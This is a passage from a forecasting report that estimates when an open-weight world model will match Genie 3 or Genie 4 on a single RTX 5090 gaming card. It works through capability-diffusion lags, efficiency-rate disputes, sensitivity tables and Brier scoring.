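or 31 FPS, comfortably above Genie 3's 24. With three passes, it would reach 22 FPS and just miss. So two steps with a noisy cache could be enough, and ABot-World-0 uses chunks of three latent frames, the length at which that method lost almost nothing. If the delay shrank in proportion, it would fall from 1.2 seconds to a little over half a second. This calculation is about speed alone. It doesn't include the extra work of remembering places, and Zheng and colleagues tested the method on short clips with a much smaller model.

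Engineering gains repeat differently, because each new model can benefit from them once. But developers increasingly start with efficient code that others have published. ABot-World-0, for example, already has a small decoder, so removing decoding time would make it only 9% faster.

Smaller networks have no such fixed limit. Distribution matching already lets a large teacher guide a student with less than a tenth as many parameters, and better training could let a 5-billion-parameter model do what now takes 14 billion. But both score networks work on the student's latents, so the teacher and student need the same encoder. If a large new generator such as MiniMax's H3 uses a different encoder from the small model, developers would first need a way to convert between their latents. A small network may also be unable to store everything a large one has learned about the world. That would matter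 more for a model that must generate any place a user describes than for one that renders a single game.

Better training can also raise the quality of a one-step or two-step model without slowing it down. Mask Forcing's training took about 14 hours on eight GPUs, which a university laboratory could afford. Several groups will therefore probably keep improving few-step quality, even if the number of steps hardly falls further.

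### Distilling an open teacher and copying a closed system

Finished videos alone aren't enough for any of the three stages. Teacher forcing starts from the weights of an existing model, consistency distillation needs the teacher's next small step from a half-finished chunk, and distribution matching needs the teacher's scores for noisy videos. Developers can get all of this from an open model. Google's customers get only the finished frames of Genie 3 or Genie 4, so they can't distil either model in this way.

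They could still train on recordings of Genie. *minWM* first trained models on real videos with camera movements estimated by software, but those models didn't follow the controls reliably. It then used videos that the open world model HY-WorldPlay had generated along chosen camera paths, and training on those worked. Footage from a world model comes with an exact record of the controls, which internet video lacks. Someone who recorded Genie sessions would also have an exact record of the key presses.

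Collecting enough footage from a closed world model would be slow. Matching the 290 hours that Matrix-Game 4.0 used for one game would take 5,800 three-minute Genie 3 sessions, and a general model would probably need many more. None of the projects described above reports training on such footage.

Copying a closed system could shorten the release lag, because it might give open developers an ability they can't yet produce themselves, such as keeping a place looking the same when the player returns after a minute. It wouldn't make their model faster. Distilling an open teacher mainly shortens the hardware lag, by making a model with an existing ability small and fast enough to run on one card. It can also shorten the release lag when the ability includes live play, since an open model that takes minutes to generate each second of video doesn't match Genie 3 on any hardware. A team that used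 Genie recordings to build a large open model would still have to distil it before it could run on an RTX 5090.

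## How lags have been used to forecast the spread of AI capabilities

Forecasters have used lags to predict when powerful language models will reach open developers and home computers. Most of the forecasts examined here aren't due until 2027 or later, but their calculations are short enough to check now. A forecast for world models could easily repeat their mistakes.

### Why leaders stay ahead while capabilities spread

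Training a program to label photographs with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute falls like this to cheaper computation and better algorithms. They write a model's performance as

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent on training, $f_h$ converts money into computer operations, and $f_a$ converts operations into performance. Both conversions improve over time, which has two effects. Under the access effect, a given performance takes a smaller budget, so more people can afford it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys higher performance, and this applies to the largest budgets too.

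A simple case shows how a short lag and a moving frontier can coexist. Suppose a leader spends $R$ times as much as a follower, performance depends only on money and efficiency, and efficiency improves by a factor of $k$ a year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level after

$$L = \frac{\ln R}{\ln k}$$

years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly improvement at about 1.3 times for hardware and 3 times for algorithms, so $k$ is 3.9. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget is then 3.4 years behind. By the time the follower gets there, the leader has moved on by another 3.4 years of progress, so the lag never closes. If $k$ were 10, the lag would be two years, but the frontier would also move faster.

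Pilz and colleagues first assume that spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that people can use only the models they train themselves, then drop these assumptions. Large developers had been doubling their training budgets every two years. In the example above, this growth adds about three months to the lag every year if the follower's budget stays the same. Large developers also keep their best methods secret, which lengthens the lag further. Releasing a model's weights shortens the lag, because people who could never have paid to train the model can then use it.

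For home computers, the release of weights matters most, since hardly anyone trains a large model at home. The formula still works, but $R$ becomes the computation a model needs divided by what the card can do, and $k$ becomes the yearly improvement in running a model. Pilz and colleagues study training, so they explain why capabilities spread but don't give a rate for their spread to home computers.

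Developments since 2023 fit the theory fairly well. By September 2026, open language models had matched ten of the thirteen latest ECI records, but closed models still led. In video, MiniMax's H3 matched the best closed systems, which can happen when a company with a frontier-class model releases its weights openly.

The leader's advantage can also shrink when better performance stops being useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost nothing and everyone else catches up. Frame rate in world models may already be close to this point, because few players would gain much beyond 60 FPS, but memory and the range of possible worlds are far from it. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Thompson writes that if small models also gain advanced capabilities, both poorer countries and cybercriminals will get better tools.

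### The lag as time to prepare

Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, distinguishes between rules aimed at the frontier and rules aimed at a fixed capability. Governments can watch the most advanced systems by following the few developers with the largest computing clusters. Keeping a particular dangerous ability out of circulation is harder, because that ability gets cheaper every year. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

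The same problem affects rules based on computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, after three years a developer needs only a twenty-seventh of the original computation to reach the same capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that inspectors would have to monitor more and more computing power, or monitor a great deal from the start.

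Toner proposes using the delay instead of trying to prevent the spread indefinitely. She calls it an adaptation buffer, the time between knowing what a frontier model will let people do and the day anyone can do it. In symbols,

$$B = T_{\text{spread}} - T_{\text{foreseen}}$$

The buffer starts when someone can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model has it, so it differs slightly from the total lag. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer even if the lag stays the same. Developers can also lengthen it by delaying the release of weights. During the buffer, a government might help power companies improve their computer security or stockpile protective equipment. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) for reducing the harm from a given level of spread, since controlling the spread gets harder as the number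 of developers grows.

The main objection, which Toner accepts, is that the buffer may be too short. A new technique could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving no buffer, and old computer systems may take years to replace. She expects that in many cases, a capability that first needs a world-class cluster will run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. That is ample time to stockpile masks but may not be enough to rebuild a national grid's computer systems.

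AISI similarly treats its measured lag of four to seven months in hacking as time for defenders with access to closed models to prepare. It warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities, because it tested only hacking. The lag varies widely even between the abilities of world models, so a lag measured in hacking is a poor guide to video. A gaming card matched Genie 3's frame rate after about five months, but Genie 3's memory of places was still unmatched after 16.

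A typical lag is also too long for someone preparing for misuse to plan around. The survival estimate for language models gave a median lag of 7.5 months, but open models had matched about a quarter of the capability levels within 5.7 months. A defence that takes 7.5 months to build would come too late about half the time. A game studio deciding when to drop its servers needs an estimate longer than the typical lag, because it loses money if the local model arrives later than expected.

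### Disputed rates of efficiency

The formula $L = \ln R / \ln k$ converts a rate of progress into a date, so the forecast depends heavily on the rate chosen. Published rates for language models range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

Ho and colleagues, whose scale underlies the ECI, put the yearly fall in the training computation needed for a given capability at about 6 times. They model capability as

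$$C_m = k' \log F_m + b_m$$

where $F_m$ is the computation used to train model $m$, $b_m$ is the quality of its algorithms and $k'$ is the gain from extra computation. To estimate $k'$, they compared models from the same family that differed mainly in size. They had only twelve such models, all from Meta's Llama series, and much of the uncertainty comes from this step. In an appendix, they instead looked directly at how much less computation later models needed to reach the same level. The results ranged from 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, and they considered this method less reliable.

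*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) directly estimates how quickly the training computation needed to reach a given capability falls. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, it fits a line through the models that had reached that score with the least training computation to date. The computation needed fell by a median factor of 16 a year across scores, and by a weighted average of about 60. The argument for this method is that it measures the progress followers make in practice, including what they learn from stronger models through distillation.

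MIRI's results range from 2 times a year at one score to about 30,000 at another. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues, thought this spread suggested that the method was unreliable. He added that newer models are more likely to have trained for the benchmarks, and that many reason at length before answering, which moves some of the computation from training to use. He still agreed that 3 times a year was too low for followers. MIRI's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 200.

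Prices provide evidence about running a model rather than training it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) collected the cost of running models on benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year among the best-value models. The paper then looked only at open models, where competition should keep prices close to costs, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall by a factor of about 3 a year, which it attributes to better algorithms. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On GPQA Diamond, they fell by a factor of 31 a year in the top group and 1.7 in the bottom group.

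The 14-billion-parameter world model from the hardware estimates needs about 18 times what an RTX 5090 can deliver. The last column gives the time each rate would take to remove that shortfall without a new card, which shows how much the choice of rate matters.

| Source of the rate | What gets cheaper | Yearly improvement | Time to gain a factor of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | running a model | 3 times | 32 months |
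| Ho and colleagues, main estimate | training a model | 6 times | 19 months |
| Ho and colleagues, appendix median | training a model | 10 times | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | training a model | 16 times | 13 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | training a model | 60 times | 8 months |

The top row is the most relevant because it concerns running costs, but even that rate may not apply to a gaming card. Some language models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word, which lowers the price but not the memory they need. Training can also get cheaper because a model can make up for weaker training by reasoning longer when it answers. A world model running at 24 FPS can't do this because it has only about 42 milliseconds per frame. The training rates are therefore probably too optimistic for a gaming card.

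### Dated forecasts for home computers

In mid-2026, several people published forecasts of when frontier-class language models would run on home computers. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, by Pateder, gave a date for an ordinary MacBook Air. The blogger solresol estimated dates for a range of machines, from specialist systems down to office computers. Osman (2026) forecast a date for the RTX 5090 in a conference talk, *The Desktop Frontier*. Yuchen Jin predicted a date for gaming PCs in a post on X that ℏεsam (2026) shared.

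| Forecast | Capability | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osman | GLM-5.2 | one RTX 5090 | late 2027 |
| Jin | Fable 5 | gaming PC | end of 2027 |
| solresol | Mythos | consumer GPU | 2028, perhaps 2029 |
| Pateder | Mythos or Fable 5 | ordinary laptop | by 2029 |

Mythos and Fable 5 are closed models from Anthropic, and GLM-5.2 is the open model from Z.ai discussed earlier. The cascade has the most explicit calculation.

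| Step | Months added | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist system to frontier model | 9 | forecasting contests and translation tests |
| Frontier model to open weights | 4 to 8 | published lags |
| Open weights to consumer GPU | 10 to 20 | no calculation |
| Consumer GPU to office computer | 12 | no calculation |

The nine-month figure comes partly from a forecasting contest on Metaculus. The five best bots, which had extra tools and instructions, beat the plain model by 5 to 11 points per question, and new models were gaining about 0.9 points a month. Dividing their lead by that monthly gain gives 6 to 12 months. The figure of 4 to 8 months appears in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which took it from outside data, so it may not be independent of Epoch AI's estimates.

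The step to a consumer GPU is the weakest part of the forecast. It contributes most of the delay, but its only support is the remark that home models now beat GPT-4o. The measured hardware lag at o3's level was only 5 to 6.5 months. The longer range could still be right for sustained work, since small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in use, and solresol expects dependability to arrive later than features.

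The forecast also depends on the starting date. solresol treats Mythos as a specialist system and expects other frontier models to equal it by the end of 2026. Adding lags of 4 to 8 months and then 10 to 20 months to that date gives February 2028 to April 2029. But Mythos Preview was already a frontier model in April 2026, and AISI found a similarly large jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that month. Counting from April 2026 with the same lags gives June 2027 to August 2028, eight months earlier. solresol says his forecasting record is poor and his past predictions were too cautious.

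Pateder assumes that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months, so most of the wait until 2029 is for models that capable to become small enough to run on a laptop. He assumes that laptops won't improve, which makes the forecast cautious in one respect but requires all the progress to come from better small models. The year in the title is when he expects such a model to match on benchmarks, and he expects real-world parity 6 to 12 months later.

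There is evidence that models can improve a lot on the same hardware. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that the top score among open models that could run on a 128 GB MacBook Pro rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index between May 2024 and May 2026. It describes this as a doubling every 10.7 months. The score can't keep growing at that rate, because two more doublings would take it to 188, which makes no sense for an index built from test scores. A MacBook Air also has far less memory than this MacBook Pro.

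Osman's forecast is easier to judge because he names the card and the model. According to AI Engineer (2026), which hosted the talk, he expects a future, smaller model to match GLM-5.2 in about 18 months and calls this conservative. That is about three times the last measured hardware lag, so "conservative" seems fair. He relies on the "densing law", the claim that models keep getting more capable for their size. A steady trend in average size doesn't guarantee that 32 GB can hold all the knowledge in a much larger model. His company's interest in local AI is also a reason to want independent figures.

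Jin compares how fast language models ran on gaming PCs two years apart. In 2024, a PC with an RTX 4090 ran Llama 3 70B at about 2 tokens a second, and in 2026 one with an RTX 5090 ran the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek V4 Flash at about 24. At 4 bits, the DeepSeek model takes up roughly 150 GB, nearly five times the card's memory, so most of it has to stay in the computer's main memory. Keeping it there works for a language model that uses a small part of its parameters at a time and whose users can wait. A world model that needs all its parameters several times per chunk would be much too slow.

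### Forecasts that have come due

In August 2025, Epoch AI put the lag between frontier models and models that run on gaming cards at 6 to 12 months. At least one later result has tested that range. A model small enough for an RTX 5090 matched o3 in April 2026, 11.9 months after o3's release, which is just inside the range and about three months later than its midpoint.

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) took the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which had been shrinking since summer 2024, and extended the trend until it reached zero. He then repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag had been flat, at just under five months. The coding lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most other lags had grown slightly. The prediction in the title was therefore mainly a warning about method. In October, Epoch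 AI still put open models 6 to 7 months behind on hacking, which gives little reason to expect a general tie in December. A linear trend also would not stop at zero, so it would soon predict that open models reach each level of capability before frontier models do.

The lag in hacking ability has produced a less precise forecast. In June 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported a warning from Andrew Strait of AISI that open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have abilities like those of Mythos. Counting from April, that would be September to November 2026. Kimi K3 came out in July, before that window, and fell well short. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a test on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, in which K3 beat GLM-5.2 but not the leading American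 models. This result doesn't refute the warning, but it shows that the best open model available can fail to match a large jump in ability even when the average lag is short.

MIRI and Shah made the most careful predictions. Both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored about 66 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025 after training with an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations. They predicted how little training a model would need to score 65 a year later. MIRI estimated $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a twentieth as many, and Shah estimated $3 \times 10^{23}$, about a thirteenth. Their 80% ranges overlapped almost entirely, so they disagreed more about how to interpret the trend than about how it would continue.

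These predictions are hard to check because the index's scale seems to have changed. The forecasters specified a date, a score and a range of error, but not the version of the index. By May 2026, Pateder was using the fourth version, and the much newer DeepSeek V4 Flash scored only 47. To check the predictions, someone would have to run the old tests on the new models.

Forecasters can misjudge a lag even when they use the same test throughout. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* argues against measuring every model with one set of benchmarks, because developers work on a benchmark until nearly all models do well and then lose interest. On one such test for world models, in which Hu and colleagues checked whether the original scene stayed in view, Waypoint-1.5 already scored slightly higher than Project Genie. A forecaster who relied on that test would conclude that the lag had vanished,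 even though no model running on a gaming card had matched Genie 3's memory.

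## Making the forecast, step by step

The middle question is when an open-weight model will first match Genie 3 on one RTX 5090, and the strict question is when one will first match Genie 4 on the same card. This report's own probabilities, given below, combine three estimates: one from past total lags, one that adds a release lag to a hardware lag, and one from the speed of the card. Readers who disagree with an input can change it and redo the arithmetic.

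### Whether a released model already qualifies

Nothing released by early December 2026 seems to settle either question, though several models meet some of the criteria for the middle one. ABot-World-0 still comes closest among pure world models, but it is too slow and doesn't retain places it has generated.

*WorldPager* goes further on memory by spreading the KV cache across the graphics card, main memory and a solid-state drive, and using the camera's movement to predict which earlier views the next chunk will need. One RTX 4090 generated 37.5 minutes of video this way without pausing to wait for stored data. It ran at only about 9.5 FPS, however, and an RTX 5090 that was 27% faster would reach 12. When the camera returned to places it had left long before, the compressed storage lowered the score on MUSIQ, an automatic measure of image quality, by about one point. MUSIQ does not measure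 whether landmarks are still in the same place.

Two systems from October, Matrix-Game 4.0 and EdenLive, keep the state of the world in code, so the middle question excludes both. Matrix-Game 4.0 came out on 15 October, according to TechNode's *Kunlun Tech releases open-source AI game system* (2026). Tripo AI released EdenLive's weights five days later and claims that it runs at 720p and over 24 FPS for several minutes on one RTX 5090 (Tripo AI, 2026). If an outsider confirms this, EdenLive is a strong candidate for the separate date that the resolver records for code-defined systems. It would still have to build worlds from the forty test images, with any language model it uses running on the same computer.

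The newest open release is Kandinsky WM 1.5, a driving model from the Russian bank Sberbank. CNews' *Сбербанк выпустил открытую модель мира Kandinsky WM 1.5* (2026) dates it to early December. It has only 2 billion parameters, and its MIT licence allows almost any use. Its developers say it beats MiniMax's much larger H3 on the physical plausibility of road scenes. However, it generates only road scenes, so it fails on range.

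A model that fails the middle question also fails the strict one, which adds sound and speech. *EchoWM* already combines both with 720p video, but the strict question requires all three to run live on one gaming card.

### An estimate from past total lags

The total lag is best measured for language models on gaming cards. Epoch AI published four averages in 2025, with a mean of 8.4 months. In the latest single case, reaching o3's level took 11.9 months. For images, the total lag behind Imagen 3 was at most 13 months. Twelve months is therefore a fair starting point.

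The lag taken from language models needs two corrections. First, language-model lags mostly start at public release, so the forecast has to add the six months or so between 5 August 2025, when Parker-Holder and Fruchter announced Genie 3, and its opening to subscribers, which brings the lag to 18 months. Second, the question requires one model to have every ability. The total lags for Genie 3's separate abilities were 5, 8, 11, 11 and over 16 months, so the longest is at least about one and a half times the middle value. Multiplying 18 by 1.5 gives a median forecast of 27 months.

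The spread around that median is a judgment. A lag can't be negative, and it can overrun by more than it can fall short, so a lognormal distribution suits it:

$$F(t) = \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/m)}{s}\right)$$

Here $F(t)$ is the probability of a match within $t$ months, $m$ is the median, $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ sets the width. With $s = 0.54$, the lag has an 80% chance of falling between half and twice the median, or between 13.5 and 54 months.

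Sixteen months have already passed without a match, which rules out the shortest lags. The forecast has to remove them and rescale the rest:

$$P(T \le t \mid T > 16) = \frac{F(t) - F(16)}{1 - F(16)}$$

The distribution gave a 17% chance of a match within 16 months. For the end of 2027, the calculation is $(0.55 - 0.17)/(1 - 0.17)$, or 46%.

| Middle question | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
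|---|---|---|---|
| Months since 5 August 2025 | 28.9 | 40.9 | 52.9 |
| Before the correction | 55% | 78% | 89% |
| Given no match in 16 months | 46% | 73% | 87% |

The lag for Genie 4 is measured from 27 October 2026, the announcement date given in The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. Subscribers waited only three weeks for access, so the starting estimate is 13 months instead of 18. A single model must also produce fitting sound, answer the player and look as good as Genie 4 in a blind test. Doubling the estimate to allow for these requirements gives a median of 26 months, and probabilities of 13%, 50% and 76% for the three dates. The one month that has already passed does not change these figures.

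### Adding a release lag and a hardware lag

| | Release lag, median | 80% range | Hardware lag, median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 | 20 months | 12.5–32 | 8 months | 3–21 |
| Genie 4 | 18 months | 9–36 | 10 months | 4–26 |

Open models matched most of Genie 3's abilities within five months, but nobody has shown one that combines them all, even on data-centre hardware. A median release lag of 20 months assumes that someone will do so fairly soon. The forecast uses a hardware lag of eight months. This is longer than the lags of about four to six and a half months for single abilities and for language models at o3's level, because the best open model, LingBot-World, is far too large for a gaming card.

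The upper end of the hardware range comes from RTFM, a closed model that World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) introduced ten weeks after Genie 3. World Labs says RTFM never forgets a place and runs in real time on a single H100. An H100's peak 8-bit speed is nearly five times that of an RTX 5090. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.5 a year, closing that gap would take about 20 months.

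The two medians for Genie 3 add up to 28 months, but the median of the total is about 30 months because both distributions have long upper tails. The upper ends of the ranges, 32 and 21 months, add up to 53 months, which is too high for the upper end of the total. If the lags are independent, the total has a 94% chance of being below 53 months, rather than 90%.

The elapsed time now counts against the release lag itself. If $f_R$ is the probability density of the release lag and $F_H$ the cumulative distribution of the hardware lag, then

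$$P(T \le t \mid R > 16) = \frac{\int_{16}^{t} f_R(r)\,F_H(t - r)\,dr}{P(R > 16)}$$

For each possible release lag $r$, the integral computes the probability that the hardware lag fits into the remaining months. For Genie 3, the results are 34% by the end of 2027, 76% by the end of 2028 and 92% by the end of 2029. For Genie 4, where almost no time has passed, they are 4%, 36% and 68%.

This treats the lags as independent, which is doubtful. A difficult ability might take a long time both to reproduce and to shrink, which would make the correlation positive. But an open model that arrives late can benefit from better compression methods and may fit on a gaming card immediately, which would make the correlation negative. A correlation of +0.5 lowers the probability for the end of 2028 from 76% to 71%, while −0.5 raises it to 85%. The figure for 2027 changes by less than one percentage point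 in either case. We have too little data to choose between these cases, so the default is zero.

### Extrapolating the speed of one card

The third estimate starts from measured speed. According to *Infinite Interactive World Rollout on a Single Desktop GPU*, the 8-bit version of ABot-World-0 ran at 13.3 FPS in July 2026. It would have to run 1.8 times as fast to reach 24 FPS.

The rate of improvement at fixed quality is uncertain. The two-step version of Causal Forcing++ was 36% faster than Self Forcing, a method from June 2025, on the same data-centre GPU and with the same small backbone, and it scored at least as well on quality. Measured by the number of passes instead, the improvement was a factor of 2.5 over roughly a year. Zhang and colleagues' nineteenfold speed-up was a one-off gain, not an annual rate. ABot-World-0's successor would reach 24 FPS around March 2027 if speed improves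 2.5 times a year, or around the end of 2027 at 1.5 times a year.

Those dates are too early according to the compute estimate. ABot-World-0 doesn't store old places. If a 5-billion-parameter model makes five passes per chunk and also uses three seconds of recent frames and six retrieved views, it needs about 475 trillion operations per second. The card delivers about 220 trillion with attention included, so the shortfall is a factor of 2.2, not 1.8. A model of that size may never look as good as Genie 3. If matching Genie 3's quality takes 14 billion active parameters and weaker compression, the shortfall is a factor of about 18 before adding memory.

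The table gives the months, counted from mid-October 2026, needed to close shortfalls of a factor of 2.2, 18 and a value in between. Each entry is $12 \ln f / \ln g$, where $f$ is the shortfall and $g$ is the factor of improvement per year.

| Shortfall | 1.5 times a year | 2.5 times a year | 4 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 23 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| 6 times | 53 months | 23 months | 16 months |
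| 18 times | 86 months | 38 months | 25 months |

Two of the nine cases fall within the 14.5 months between mid-October 2026 and the end of 2027, six fall before the end of 2028, and seven before the end of 2029. Weighting the cases equally gives probabilities of 22%, 67% and 78% for those dates. Genie 4's sound generator, language model and better human motion all need computing power. If they double each shortfall, the probabilities fall to 11%, 33% and 56%.

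### The combined forecast

The speed estimate gets a weight of 20%, because it shows when the card could run such a model, not when somebody will train and publish one. The other two estimates get 40% each. All three draw on much of the same evidence, especially ABot-World-0 and LingBot-World, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The forecast averages their probabilities for each date, because averaging the three median dates would hide the chance of a very late match.

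The calculation so far assumes that somebody releases the weights. Alibaba's closed video models and a run of takeovers are reasons to doubt this. The Indian Express puts AMD's purchase of World Labs at $8.2 billion and reports that the carmaker Rivian has bought another simulation company, Third Dimension. But Skywork, Tripo AI and Sberbank all released weights within seven weeks in late 2026. A 10% chance that no suitable weights ever appear seems reasonable for a Genie 3-class model, and 15% for a Genie 4-class model, which will be worth more to sell.

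| | Genie 3, 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | Genie 4, 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past total lags (40%) | 46% | 73% | 87% | 13% | 50% | 76% |
| Release plus hardware lag (40%) | 34% | 76% | 92% | 4% | 36% | 68% |
| Speed on one card (20%) | 22% | 67% | 78% | 11% | 33% | 56% |
| Weighted average | 36% | 73% | 87% | 9% | 41% | 69% |
| **This report's forecast** | **33%** | **66%** | **79%** | **8%** | **35%** | **59%** |

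Each column gives the probability of a match by the end of that year. The last row is the average multiplied by 0.90 for Genie 3 and 0.85 for Genie 4. The probability of a match reaches 50% around the middle of 2028 for Genie 3 and the middle of 2029 for Genie 4.

The allowance for closed weights should grow as time passes without a match. If $q$ is the present allowance and $S$ the chance that even a world with open releases would have produced no match by then, the new allowance is

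$$q' = \frac{q}{q + (1-q)S}$$

If 2027 ends without a match, $S$ is 0.64 and the 10% allowance becomes 15%.

### How far each assumption moves it

The table changes one assumption at a time for the middle question.

| Changed assumption | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 66% | 79% |
| Needing every ability at once adds no delay to past lags | 40% | 71% | 82% |
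| Needing every ability at once doubles past lags | 27% | 60% | 74% |
| Median hardware lag of 4 months | 40% | 71% | 81% |
| Median hardware lag of 16 months | 25% | 56% | 72% |
| Correlation of +0.5 between the lags | 33% | 64% | 77% |
| Correlation of −0.5 between the lags | 33% | 69% | 80% |
| Methods improve 1.5 times a year | 29% | 60% | 71% |
| Methods improve 4 times a year | 35% | 72% | 83% |
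| Suitable weights certain to appear | 36% | 73% | 87% |
| 25% chance that none ever appear | 27% | 55% | 66% |
| Ignoring the 16 months already passed | 41% | 69% | 80% |

The hardware lag matters most for 2027, and the release of weights matters most for 2029. The correlation hardly matters, though it is the hardest input to estimate. Optimistic values for every input except the correlation give a 55% chance of a match by the end of 2027 and 91% by the end of 2028. Pessimistic values give 13% and 37%.

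The forecast for Genie 4 is more sensitive to the allowance for combining abilities. Multiplying the 13-month starting point by 1.5 instead of 2 raises the probability for the end of 2028 from 35% to 42%, and multiplying it by 3 lowers the probability to 26%. Raising the chance of closed weights from 15% to 30% lowers the 2028 probability to 29%.

The forecast depends more on its wording than on most of these numbers. If code-defined worlds counted, the probability of a Genie 3-class system by the end of 2027 would be about 60%. That figure is a judgment based on Tripo AI's claims for EdenLive, not a calculation.

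### Common mistakes

The most serious error is to treat the release lag as the total lag. For example, a forecaster might see that LingBot-World does about as well as Project Genie and conclude that home users are only months behind. Leaving the hardware lag out of the two-part estimate raises the probability for the end of 2027 from 34% to 78%. Forecasts with this error usually name no graphics card or rely on results from eight data-centre GPUs. It is also a mistake to count the hardware lag twice by adding it to Epoch AI's figure of 6 to 12 months, which already includes it.

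Counting only completed catch-ups is a harder mistake to notice, because every number in the calculation can be correct. The four finished lags for Genie 3's abilities have a median of 9.5 months and a maximum of 11. On that evidence, a full match should have arrived by July 2026. A predicted date that has already passed is an obvious sign of the mistake. An earlier sign is a table of lags with no entries beginning with "over", the label for catch-ups that are still unfinished.

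Demonstration clips can mislead in a different way, because developers choose which runs to show. CNews describes a half-hour drive around Moscow's Garden Ring that Kandinsky WM 1.5 generated, but the model had photographs of the real streets to guide it. The clip is therefore weak evidence that the model can keep a street consistent from memory alone. Xu and colleagues note that most existing benchmarks use clips of 5 to 10 seconds, which are too short to reveal drift or forgetting.

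A claim is suspect if it comes without the number of attempts, a record of the key presses or uncut footage of a return to an earlier place. Hu and colleagues give a useful example of how to check a claim. They ran each scene five times, then tested whether their main conclusions held in all ten possible sets of three runs.

People can also change the target after a candidate appears. Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave 24 FPS for Genie 3, for example, but Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* gives a range of 20 to 24. If an open model runs at 21 FPS, its supporters will quote the lower figure and sceptics the higher one. Lowering the threshold to 20 would bring the speed extrapolation forward by about two months at the 2.5-fold rate. The middle question should keep its required average of 24, even if Genie 3 itself turns out to be slightly slower. Sceptics can also change the target by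 comparing a new model with Genie 4 when the question names Genie 3. If the threshold changes, the forecaster should open a new question with its own forecast and still score the old one.

### What should change the forecast

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of news should change the forecast. It is the probability of the news if a match is coming by the deadline, divided by its probability if no match is coming. The forecaster multiplies the current odds by this ratio. For example, a probability of 33% means odds of 0.33 to 0.67, or about 0.49. News that is twice as likely if a match is coming doubles the odds to 0.98, a probability of about 50%.

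| Observation in the first half of 2027 | Likelihood ratio | Genie 3 match by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider confirms that an open pure world model keeps landmarks in place for 60 seconds, on any hardware | 1.5 | 42% |
| An outsider measures a general pure world model at 720p, 24 FPS and under half a second of delay on one RTX 5090 | 2 | 50% |
| An open model running live on data-centre GPUs gets 45% of blind votes against Genie 3 | 3 | 60% |
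| By the end of June, no pure world model with memory of places exceeds 20 FPS at 720p on one RTX 5090 | 0.5 | 20% |

The ratios are judgments. The forecaster shouldn't multiply them all together, because one strong model could produce several of these observations at once. The benchmark by Xu and colleagues could give an early signal with less work than the full landmark test. If a model running live on a gaming card matched Genie 3's memory score of 0.61 in an independent test, a ratio of about 1.5 would again be reasonable.

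Some events require recalculating an input instead. If an open model passed every condition of the middle question on data-centre hardware at the end of March 2027, the release lag would be over, its weights would already be public, and only the hardware lag would remain. With a median hardware lag of 8 months, the chance of a match on one RTX 5090 would be 56% by the end of 2027 and 90% by the end of 2028. If Skywork, Robbyant and Alibaba's mapping laboratory all stopped publishing weights, raising the allowance for closed weights from 10% to 25% would lower the original 2027 figure to 27%.

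The absence of news matters too. If 2027 ends with no match and no other relevant development, the probability for the end of 2028 becomes

$$\frac{0.66 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = 0.49$$

It falls from 66% to 49%. Leaving it at 66% would amount to moving the forecast date back by a year without admitting it.

### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and what happened:

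$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the forecast probability and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened by the deadline and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose an open model matches Genie 3 on one RTX 5090 in September 2028, and none matches Genie 4 by the end of 2029.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
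|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 3 by the end of 2027 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.109 |
| Genie 3 by the end of 2028 | 0.66 | 1 | 0.116 |
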